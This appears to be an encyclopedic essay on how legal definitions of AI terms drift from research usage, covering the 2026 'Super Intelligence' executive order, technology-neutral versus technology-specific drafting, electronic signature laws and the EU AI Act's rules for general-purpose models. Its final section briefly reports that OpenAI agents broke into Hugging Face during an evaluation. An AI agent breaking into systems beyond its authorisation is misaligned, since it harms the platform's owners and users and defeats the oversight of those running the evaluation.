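# Statutory Definitions of Technical AI Terms and Their Drift from Research Usage

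## How a technical word becomes a legal term

Legislators take many of the technical words in artificial intelligence (AI) laws from research, including "AI model", "transparency" and "AI" itself. A statutory definition states what such a word means in a law, and that meaning applies wherever the law uses the word, even if engineers or dictionaries define it differently. Researchers, however, keep changing how they use the word, and they build systems that the drafters did not foresee. Drift is the growing gap between what a term means in a legal text and what it means, or refers to, in current research. Lawyers and technologists disagree about how much harm drift does and how to draft laws with it in mind.

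### The order of 29 September 2026

An unusually clear case is Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. It requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the requirement applies from the signing onward, and only as far as the law permits, to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Statutes keep the old term, as do existing regulations, contracts and grants until they are amended.

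Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, traced the name to Trump's speech at the UN General Assembly about a week before the order, in which he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order.

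None of this changed what any law covers. In the order, SI covers whatever AI covers in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. On a natural reading, that includes spam filters and software that suggests films, so the federal government's term for both is now super intelligence.

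The phrase "super intelligence" already had a different meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called it an existing term of art, and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) gives the established sense as hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across a broad range of tasks. Six days before Trump signed his order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban such machines, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses the word in nearly the same sense, defining "artificial superintelligence" as an AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could be easily modified to do so. The definition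 also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who tried to evade the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

Even the Sanders and Casar bill departs slightly from the research meaning, because "match or exceed" is a looser test than "exceed". If the bill passed, an agency could describe its spam filter as "super intelligence" while prosecutors charged somebody with building "artificial superintelligence", and both would be using their own legal texts correctly.

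The order also began work on a new definition. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to submit proposed legislative wording. The submission had to cover how federal law should define super intelligence, whether to change the statutes that already mention AI, and what more the executive branch should do. The adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November 2026. No draft seems to have become public by early December. Dickey and Wiley Rein both describe a duty to submit the text but don't mention publishing it, so a draft may well exist.

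We can only guess what it would contain. Wiley Rein expected Kratsios to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he discussed economic growth, national competitiveness, model testing and cybersecurity, and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. These policy aims give little idea of how he would define the technology.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary AI standards and risk guidance, has announced that it is changing the wording of its communications. Companies will read "SI" in federal documents, as Dickey pointed out, while state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires continue to use "AI". For now this is little more than a nuisance, because the two terms are interchangeable. They would no longer be if Congress enacted a separate definition of super intelligence.

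### Defined and undefined words

The reader of a statute replaces a defined term with its definition wherever the term occurs, and disregards whatever the word suggests in other contexts. By convention, a definition that uses "means" is exhaustive, while one that uses "includes" can also cover things it doesn't list.

A statutory definition also has a limited scope. The US definition of AI, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, begins "In this chapter". It therefore governs one chapter of the US Code, on a federal initiative for AI research, and applies elsewhere only when another text adopts it. Trump's order of January 2025 did so in one line, under which AI "has the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)" (Federal Register, 2025). Borrowing a definition saves effort and keeps federal usage uniform, but it also means that wording written to organise research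 funding can be applied to questions its drafters never considered.

This kind of copying is normal. In the framing chapters of a handbook of AI definitions for the policy group Aspen Digital, Garcia and Tursman found that almost every definition of AI in existing or proposed law derives from one of four earlier texts. Legislative staff told the project's researchers that they copy definitions whole, alter them lightly or combine them, often for laws with quite different goals. This can leave out companion terms that limited the original definition.

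Terms coined by researchers enter law the same way. Researchers at Stanford coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Drafters soon put the term into executive orders under President Joe Biden, federal bills, and SB-53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. If the Stanford researchers now change how they use the term, its definition in California law will not change with it.

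When lawmakers leave a word undefined, readers have to find its meaning outside the text. Judges may turn to ordinary usage, to the usage of a trade or profession, or to the purpose of the law, and the answer can depend on which year's usage they consult. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not include "transparency" in its article of definitions. An undefined word can follow changes in usage more easily than a defined one, but nobody can be sure of its exact meaning until a court has ruled.

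### The instruments

The weight of a legal definition depends on the kind of document it appears in. In the United States the main kind is the statute, which a legislature passes and courts enforce. An executive order ranks well below a statute. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes such orders as directives from the president to executive branch officials. Blank Rome Government Relations' *President Donald Trump Executive Order Tracker* adds that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them; lawyers treat the power as inherent in the office. This is why Trump could tell agencies which name to use for AI but had to ask for draft legislation to set its legal definition.

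Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in January 2025, as GovTech's *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader* recounts. The order's definitions lapsed with it, though legislators who had copied them could keep using them.

Agencies add guidance on how they read the statutes they administer. Companies can learn from it what the regulator will probably do, but it does not bind courts, and in the United States it now carries less weight with them. Until 2024, federal judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. Garcia and Tursman conclude that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies and must get them right in the legislative text. This slightly overstates the ruling's effect, because the Court left room for statutes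 that expressly give an agency the power to define a term. But where a statute is merely silent or vague, judges now decide what it means.

An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies in every member state without national legislation. Its binding rules are in numbered articles. The legislators give their reasons in the recitals, the paragraphs before the articles. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself or override an article. Explaining a word in a recital therefore guides readers but does not fix the word's meaning as a definition would. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also publishes guidelines, but the Court of Justice can disagree with them.

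Some EU laws also let the Commission adopt delegated acts, which change or supplement non-essential parts of the law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use them to revise certain technical figures without putting the whole statute back through the legislative process.

Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where experts, many of them from industry, agree on requirements and vocabulary. Companies follow most standards voluntarily. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law. Standards usually include their own definitions, so an engineer may face one meaning of a term in the research literature, another in the regulation and a third in the standard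 meant to implement that regulation.

### Fit between a definition and its purpose

A definition can be flawed when a legislature adopts it, before any drift. It is over-inclusive if it covers things the law's purpose does not require, and under-inclusive if it misses things the purpose does require. A definition can be both. Suppose a legislature wants to stop unfair automated hiring and writes a law regulating "machine-learning systems". The law would cover the spam filter on the recruiter's inbox but not a spreadsheet formula that rejects every applicant with a gap in employment.

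Garcia and Tursman see the same tradeoff in every definition in their handbook, between a narrow wording that is easy to evade and a broad one that covers ordinary software. They add that drafters often rely on companion terms such as "developer", "high-risk system" or "consequential decision" to set the law's actual scope. A very broad definition of AI may therefore do little damage if the law's duties apply only to, say, systems that decide who gets a loan, but it would be a serious mistake in a law that bans or licenses everything the definition covers.

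Some drafters want a boundary they can measure, and for the most capable models they have generally chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, a string of digits with an exponent, and one addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one FLOP. For large language models engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

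training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model uses about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

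FLOP in this sense is a total number of operations, whereas the similar term "FLOPS" or "FLOP/s" is the number of operations a chip performs each second. Training the same model takes the same number of FLOP whether it is done in a month or a year. The count does not measure the quality of the training data or what the finished model can do, so it is only a proxy for capability or danger.

### Three kinds of drift

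Legal and research meanings diverge in more than one way, and people who complain of outdated definitions do not always specify which they mean.

Sometimes research usage changes while the legal definition stays the same. Congress's definition of AI dates from the start of 2021 and describes systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people in the field have increasingly used "AI" for systems that write text and make images.

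Lawmakers sometimes give a word its own meaning from the start. "Super Intelligence" in the September 2026 order is a clear example.

Sometimes the legal wording stays fixed and clear, but what it covers changes. A law for models above a fixed number of FLOP may cover only a few very large models in its first year and many ordinary products some years later, as chips get cheaper. New technology can have the same effect on laws without numbers. Garcia and Tursman mention early American telecommunications law, which Congress wrote around voice calls over dedicated circuits. When packet-switched networks arrived, regulators found them hard to classify.

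When research usage of a term has changed since a statute was enacted, a judge may be able to help by choosing between the meaning at enactment and the current one. A term with its own legal meaning needs no updating because that meaning hasn't drifted, but readers may assume the familiar meaning and never look up the definition. If a clear threshold now covers the wrong models, a judge can do very little, and someone with the authority to change the text has to act.

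Views differ on how to draft such terms. Supporters of technology-neutral drafting want rules about functions and effects, so that the law need not name a technique that may soon be obsolete. Supporters of technology-specific drafting prefer to name techniques, artefacts or measurements, because companies and regulators can then tell who is covered. A third group expects any wording to become outdated and wants officials to be able to revise it without a new statute. Others doubt that legal and research usage need to match, because they think a term can serve its legal purpose well even when researchers use the word differently.

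## The case for technology-neutral definitions

People want the law to protect them from fraud, injury and unfair treatment, and they care much less about which tool caused the harm. Supporters of technology-neutral drafting conclude that a law should describe the harm, or the job a device does, rather than the technology. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, presents an uncompromising version of this argument. AEI argues that technologies and marketing terms change quickly but human interests don't. It notes that killing was already illegal, whether the killer used a hammer or a threshing machine, and says a legislature that wants to stop discrimination should ban discrimination. Such a ban needs no definition of AI that could go out of date.

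Most supporters of technology neutrality accept that some fields need their own rules and ask only that drafters write those rules in terms of functions or results. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) gives emissions trading as a typical example. The state limits emissions and lets companies trade permits. A factory can then install a cleaner furnace, change fuel or produce less, so the statute doesn't need to list approved furnaces.

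Supporters expect technology-neutral definitions to have three benefits. The definitions can cover new techniques without amendment, which helps because legislatures rarely have time to revise a law. Products that do the same job carry the same duties, so a company can't escape a rule by switching techniques. Engineers can also meet a requirement in ways the drafters never thought of.

### What "neutral" can mean

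These benefits correspond to different meanings of "neutrality". In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) found that people who recommended neutrality for information technology used the term in several different senses, and asked whether it was self-evidently desirable.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) distinguishes three senses of neutrality. The first is non-discrimination, meaning that technologies with equivalent functions get equal treatment. The second is legislative sustainability, a law's ability to withstand technical change without constant amendment. The third is that the state should not determine the path of innovation, as in the slogan that governments shouldn't pick winners. Meyers and colleagues think all three lead to much the same advice in practice, which is to define things by function, specify outcomes, and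 leave the details to regulators.

People may support technology neutrality for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Ojanen, building on Reed, points out that people who want a long-lived law want it to reach new situations, while people who want room for innovation usually want to restrict its reach. If a broadly worded law already covers a new kind of AI, someone who values longevity will call this a success, but someone who values innovation may see a burden on a product that nobody has shown to be harmful.

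Reed later distinguished neutrality from equivalence, the principle that the law should treat online and offline activity alike. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, equivalence is about which legal principle should apply, while neutrality is about which rule should put that principle into effect. A legislature that decides fraud should be equally illegal on paper and online must still choose between a rule about deception in general and one about forged emails.

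Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality mainly as guidance for drafters, and as a matter of degree. Legislation should be abstract enough to outlast particular technologies, but not so abstract that people can't tell what it requires. The right level of abstraction depends on the goal of the rule, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is to interpret the text. This claim is more modest than AEI's and easier to defend. Drafters who follow it might even have reason to name a specific technique if the field is settled and that technique is dominant.

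### Telecommunications and the EU principle

The EU first enacted the principle of technology neutrality in its 2002 telecommunications framework, Directive 2002/21/EC. Phone calls, television and internet traffic could now travel over the same cables, so separate rules for each network made less sense. Article 8, headed *Policy objectives and regulatory principles* (2007) in a later consolidated version, required member states to ensure that their regulators took "the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral". Regulators had to give neutrality great weight but could still depart from it.

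The directive's definitions followed the same approach. It defines an "electronic communications network" as transmission systems and other resources that permit the conveyance of signals by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic means (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2002). The drafters added a list, from satellites to electricity cables, to show that they were leaving nothing out. Meyers and colleagues credit the definition with accommodating many technologies that arrived after 2002.

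The directive's definition of an "electronic communications service" worked less well. It covered services that consist wholly or mainly in conveying signals over electronic communications networks. This wording also mentions no technique, but it suited telephone companies, which carry the signal themselves, far better than internet calling applications, which run over other companies' networks. Meyers and colleagues describe years of complaints that services doing the same job had different obligations, until the EU rewrote the definition in its Electronic Communications Code of 2018.

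Birnhack's *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* offers a general explanation for failures like this. Even when a law names no technology, its drafters usually had one in mind, and a new technology exposes their assumptions. Neutral wording can therefore drift too, and the drift is harder to spot in advance because the text mentions no obsolete device that would reveal it.

Technology neutrality nonetheless spread in European lawmaking. In *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, Almada calls it a popular slogan and finds it in the Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act.

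### Two laws on electronic signatures

Electronic signatures were one of Koops's test cases, and American laws on them have used both drafting styles, which allows a direct comparison. In February 1995 Utah adopted the first comprehensive statute on digital signatures and based it on public-key cryptography.

In this technique, the signer has two mathematically related keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anybody may have. Software condenses the document into a short fingerprint and transforms the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the document. If they match, the holder of the private key made the signature, and nobody has altered the document since. The check doesn't identify the holder, so the system relies on a certification authority, a trusted third party that verifies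 a person's identity and issues a certificate linking that person to a public key.

Utah's Digital Signature Act gave digitally signed documents the same legal force as signed paper and regulated the certification authorities. Officials expected a lively market. One official, Danielson, told Government Technology that the private sector would build the system under light regulation, with national banks certifying keys for large transactions and the corner body shop issuing keys for small ones. According to Deseret News' *Utah Law Making Digital Waves Around World*, California, Washington, Chile and Germany were among the governments that used the Act as a model.

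Some lawyers had early doubts about digital signature legislation. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* opened its list of ten policy questions by asking whether such legislation was necessary at all. Supporters blamed the lack of a certification industry on legal obstacles, which they expected a statute to remove. The article said it was unclear whether lawmakers had considered the long-term consequences.

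Congress took the opposite approach in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, which President Bill Clinton signed on 30 June 2000. E-SIGN essentially defines an electronic signature as any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to, or logically associates with, a record and adopts with the intent to sign. A typed name, a click on "I accept" or a public-key signature can qualify. Hays called the Act a triumph of function over form in *The E-Sign Act of 2000*. E-SIGN also limits states' power to give one signing technology higher legal status than others.

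The Utah Legislature had adopted almost the same definition earlier that year, in its version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states. In the same session, its *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) turned a state agency's duty to act as a certification authority into an option. Utah had both a neutral signature law and a public-key signature law for six years.

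By the end of 2005, state senator Lyle Hillyard was planning to repeal the older law. The blog post *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) did not object, since nobody was using the law, but argued that Utah should become a certification authority itself and issue a digital signature with every driver's licence. The governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006, and it took effect on 1 May. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the Act's commitment to one technology, which conflicted with the technology-neutral laws of 2000, and to the failure of public-key signatures to catch on in the state.

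Utah's repeal bill, *S.B. 20*, shows how much maintenance the technology-specific law had needed. It lists 29 sections for removal, 18 of which legislators had already repealed and re-enacted in 1996, a year after the original Act. As introduced, the bill also amended 12 sections elsewhere in the state code, including rules on notaries, company filings and controlled substances, mostly to remove references to the Act.

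E-SIGN is still in force, and Justia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2025) shows that Utah's current code refers to it. Its wording has also covered techniques that few people foresaw in 2000. Slaw's *Prescribing Technology by Law* (2019) recounts that when US legislators began passing laws to confirm that blockchain signatures count as electronic signatures, many commentators thought the laws unnecessary because the existing neutral definitions obviously covered such signatures. The article identifies a precedent in a Pennsylvania law of the 1890s that declared typewriting to be writing.

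This is good evidence for neutral drafting, though less clear-cut than it looks. Public-key cryptography never became obsolete. Browsers use it whenever they open a secure website, and Utah's notaries could still use it under the neutral rules after the repeal. But legislators had also written a business model into the law, in which ordinary people would obtain certificates from regulated authorities, and that model failed. E-SIGN lasted partly because it requires so little. It prevents courts from rejecting a signature merely for being electronic, but the parties must still prove whose signature it is.

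In 2023 Utah reintroduced the term "digital signature" with a new meaning. It now meant a tamper-evident, immutable electronic seal equivalent in function and status to a notary's seal, according to the National Notary Association's *UT House Bill 470*. This definition describes a function and names no form of cryptography, but an engineer who learned the term from the 1995 Act would hardly recognise it.

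### Neutrality in the AI Act

Ojanen tested the principle on the EU AI Act by analysing nine documents that mention neutrality or durability (EU officials use the term "future-proof" for the latter). The documents include the final Act, the Commission's 2021 proposal and its published questions and answers, a paper by the French, German and Italian governments, and statements from industry and civil society.

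The EU institutions treated technology neutrality and future-proofing almost as synonyms. The Commission wanted a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and the Parliament wanted one that could apply to future systems. The resulting definition covers systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs, whatever technique they use. Industry groups used "neutrality" to mean something closer to market freedom, and in 2023 they invoked it, as the three governments did, to oppose special rules for general-purpose models. Civil society organisations cared about how long fundamental rights would stay protected, and complained that the draft gave no way to update its list of banned practices. Ojanen concludes that the parties used neutrality to advance their own interests without defining it.

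The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the Act violated neutrality by covering many kinds of AI when only uninterpretable machine learning raised new concerns. Ojanen replies that the Center was asking for a technology-specific rule, since a law confined to machine learning would single out one technique. The confusion arises because a law about AI can't be neutral between AI and other technologies, and can at most be neutral among ways of building AI.

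Ojanen's main finding is that a technology-neutral law can still become outdated. The 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, as the principle recommends, and assumed that each system had an intended purpose. The model underlying ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no single purpose, so the proposal was outdated before it became law. Legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models. These rules depart from neutrality, but Ojanen argues that the Act would have been severely outdated without them.

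Supporters of strict neutrality would find that history hard to explain away. The broader conclusion is less certain, because Ojanen judges durability largely by whether new systems fall within the law's scope. A company that thinks the scope was always too wide would judge durability differently. The Act was also very new in 2025, and Ojanen accepts that its durability will depend on enforcement.

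Meyers and colleagues, writing in November 2025 for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, argue that the Act also departs from neutrality in a less visible way. It is written for one form of the AI value chain, the sequence of businesses between a model's developer and its users. In this form, one company provides a model, a second builds a system on it, and a third, the "deployer", uses the system. Actual products often don't fit this structure. Developers train models on the outputs of other models, a single application may send each question to the most suitable of several models, and hosting platforms distribute large numbers of models without fitting any of the main roles. With AI agents, which work autonomously on changing tasks, much of the risk comes from choices about how to deploy them.

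Suppose an application that is not "high-risk" under the Act contributes to a death, and its model falls below the Act's threshold for "systemic risk". The application's provider may have to inform the authorities under general product rules, but the model's provider has no reporting duty under the Act. If the model were above the threshold, its provider would have to report serious incidents to the authorities but would still have no specific duty to warn other companies that build on the same model.

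Meyers and colleagues therefore propose "value-chain neutrality", under which the law would avoid favouring one way of organising the industry unless a higher goal, such as accountability, justified it. One company would still be primarily responsible before a product reaches the market, and afterwards every company in the chain would have to share the information that others need to deal with incidents. The project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which both have a large commercial stake in these rules, though the authors alone are responsible for its views. Readers can check the gaps they identify against the Act's text. It is less certain that looser roles would close those gaps, because companies that share a duty may find it easy to leave it to one another.

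### Who decides what a general term covers

The main objection to neutral drafting is that it leaves decisions for other people to make later. If a statute requires "appropriate" accuracy, someone still has to determine how accurate a medical system must be. Under the AI Act, the European bodies that write harmonised standards do much of this work. Ojanen warns that industry dominates these bodies, that few outsiders can see how they work, and that they may settle questions about rights and acceptable risk in technical language, outside any elected assembly.

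Technology-neutral rules also leave companies less certain about how to comply. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) compares a rule that requires a certain component with one that requires a certain level of performance. Any company can understand the first, but the second may leave it guessing which technology will pass. Large firms can hire specialists to find out, so the uncertainty is worst for small ones.

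Even some supporters of neutrality dislike functional definitions of AI itself. AEI quotes the definition in Colorado's AI law, which resembles the EU's, and challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from it. Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, wants privacy law to be technology-neutral but wants precise definitions in any separate AI law, because broad ones would cover spreadsheets and routine marketing analysis. Stout's two positions are compatible because a privacy law can use the concept of personal data to limit its scope, while an AI law may have to rely largely on its definition of AI.

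There is also evidence against the claim that technology-neutral definitions last longer. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg found that US copyright law had needed countless revisions even though Congress has built it around neutral default rules for about four decades. Greenberg considers technology neutrality often self-defeating.

Koops proposes that statutes state the goal in general terms and that more concrete, lower-level rules give certainty about current technology, with authorities reviewing those rules periodically. For small firms, Maxwell and Bourreau describe the simpler remedy of adding examples of technologies that satisfy a neutral rule while leaving companies free to use others. Meyers and colleagues add that regulators have more expertise than legislatures and can revise their guidance faster. On this view, the legislature still makes the political choice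 when it sets the goal and leaves the method to specialists.

This reply deals with certainty better than with accountability. Guidance and examples can tell a small company what to do, but they don't give voters more control over the people who write them. Making this reply also means conceding that someone must eventually name techniques. Meyers and colleagues observe that the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are less neutral than the Act they interpret, so the technical distinctions that legislators kept out of the definition have reappeared in a document that no parliament voted on.

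## The case for naming techniques and setting numbers

If somebody eventually has to name techniques, supporters of technology-specific drafting would rather the legislature did it, in a statute that anyone can read. They also want people to be able to tell in advance whether a rule applies to them, and a number or a named device often lets them do so without a lawyer. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company can count its users to find out whether it meets that threshold, but it would have to guess whether a rule for "influential" platforms covered it.

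Numerical thresholds can also protect small developers. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposed applying the Digital Services Act's method to AI. The European Parliament had recently adopted a draft of the AI Act that set nine duties for every developer of a foundation model, a term it defined much as the Stanford researchers had. The essay objected that a start-up would have the same duties as OpenAI, which could afford them far more easily. It suggested a short official list of "systemic" models, chosen by measures such as investment, training compute and downloads. Training GPT-4 had cost over $100 million, so a spending threshold near that level would have excluded nearly every developer, and developers could have checked this in their own accounts. But a company can plan its next model to fall just below the threshold.

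### Ohm's argument about surveillance

Supporters of specific drafting also see an advantage in how specific rules age. The American law professor Paul Ohm argued this in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), which begins by answering three common arguments for neutrality.

One argument for technology-neutral law is consistency. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the National Security Agency had to follow much more procedure to intercept a foreigner's call if it travelled by fibre-optic cable rather than satellite. Officials under President George W. Bush called this arbitrary. Ohm replies that some differences between technologies ought to matter. For example, whether border guards may search a laptop as freely as a notepad depends on how much of a person's life each one holds, and after that comparison, a "principle" of neutrality adds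 nothing. Belief in the principle may even have made Congress less careful. The officials said that almost all transoceanic calls went by satellite in 1978, but David Kris, later a senior Justice Department official, found this exaggerated, since undersea cables also carried large numbers. Ohm does not settle which history is right, but he suspects that Congress failed to see why it mattered.

Supporters of neutral laws also argue that such laws keep up with technology, and Ohm answers that they do so by becoming over-inclusive. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telecommunications carriers to build systems that police can wiretap. The act's wording is neutral, although the hearings dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and some internet calling, over the objections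 of libraries and universities, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Ohm objects that a law extended in this way loses its connection to the evidence Congress considered.

The last argument is that legislators understand technology poorly and should leave the details to others. Ohm points out that in surveillance, those others are usually the agencies that do the surveillance, and their record gives little reason to trust them unchecked.

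Ohm's argument for specific laws rests on what happens when a new technology falls outside their wording. The 1986 law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers somebody dials, covered "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. That wording still applied when people moved from landlines to cordless and then mobile phones, a change that Ohm thinks raised no question serious enough for a new debate. It did not cover the internet, so the Justice Department had to ask Congress for new authority. Congress granted it in 2001, after the share of American households with internet access at home had risen from 18% in 1997 to 41.5% in 2000.

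Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" and considers it better timed than any fixed expiry date. If the law had lapsed every four years, Congress would have had almost nothing to discuss in 1990. With a ten-year term, Congress would have considered the internet too early in 1996 and too late in 2006.

This leaves a period in which no statute covers the new technology. Ohm thinks the gap is tolerable because background rules apply in the meantime. The main one is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has generally asked whether surveillance invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, whatever device the police use. The answer is often unclear, which Ohm welcomes here because unsure government lawyers will neither ban a new technique outright nor approve it without limits. Phone and internet companies are also cautious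 because they fear lawsuits from their customers. Ohm admits the irony that these background rules are themselves technology-neutral and that Congress could not safely write technology-specific statutes without them.

Drafters must still decide how specific to be. In 2002 Congress ordered reports on the FBI's internet-monitoring tool, which it identified by its model name, DCS-1000. Ohm finds that name far too narrow and "software" far too broad. He recommends a term one or two levels more general than the most specific description, such as "packet-capture device". Koops, who starts from technology neutrality, gives similar advice about choosing a level of abstraction.

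The pen register example is less favourable to Ohm than it first appears. Congress refused the Justice Department's first few requests, then changed the statute in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new wording, "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", was technology-neutral, so investigators would not have to return to Congress when the technology next changed.

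The argument also depends on who loses when a rule expires. Investigators want clear legal authority, so they have a reason to go back to Congress. A company whose new product falls outside an AI law has no such reason, and the people it might harm may not know about the gap. Expiry therefore works better for checking government powers than for keeping companies' duties up to date.

### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

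EU legislators had to choose between the two styles while negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft assumed that an AI system had an intended purpose, so it did not fit foundation models. *A law for foundation models* said that a small company that turned a large model into a commercial product would likely be liable for design choices it could not inspect, while the model's developer would avoid responsibility. The Parliament tried to fix this with its nine duties.

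Industry groups objected that the Act was supposed to be neutral. In September CCIA Europe (2023), leading a group of 15 associations, urged negotiators to regulate high-risk applications rather than the underlying technology. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in November, insisting in their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The governments opposed a "two-tier approach" with stricter rules for some models. They wanted every developer to publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits, under codes of conduct that would carry no sanctions at first.

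The paper never uses the word "neutral", although The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported the argument in those terms. The Decoder also reported that the three governments feared customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the major, mostly American providers, as an earlier proposal would have done. That fear complicates the claim that thresholds help small developers, because customers may take an exemption to mean that nobody has checked the product.

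Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the governments' position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, two European foundation model developers. In Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), an unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war". On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act could weaken it or make it fail.

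Some of the industry's objections had little to do with neutrality. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement by 33 industry representatives, complained that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact" and that the concept was not future-proof. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), which other technology associations also signed, said the proposed criteria had no clear link to the risk of the systems that companies would build on the models. DIGITALEUROPE's complaint is an argument for writing a number into the law, although by BSA's reasoning that number might measure the wrong thing. The three governments wanted "clear and precise" definitions, which are hard to write without describing the technology.

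Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept the special rules, and the two tiers that the three governments had opposed became law. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, as the final text calls it, must document the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds a fixed amount.

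### How well the model rules have worked

Ojanen's claim that the Act would have been severely outdated without these rules became easier to test in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 2 August, the Commission gained enforcement powers over model providers, which let it evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

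The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which are closer to the neutral ideal, did not yet apply. Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that EU legislators have postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators did so partly because the technical standards meant to fill in the general requirements were not ready. Without the model rules, the Commission would have had little legal basis for threatening OpenAI in September 2026.

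However, the rules also have gaps. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the rules may not have covered every model involved. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not discuss which versions were available in the EU. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

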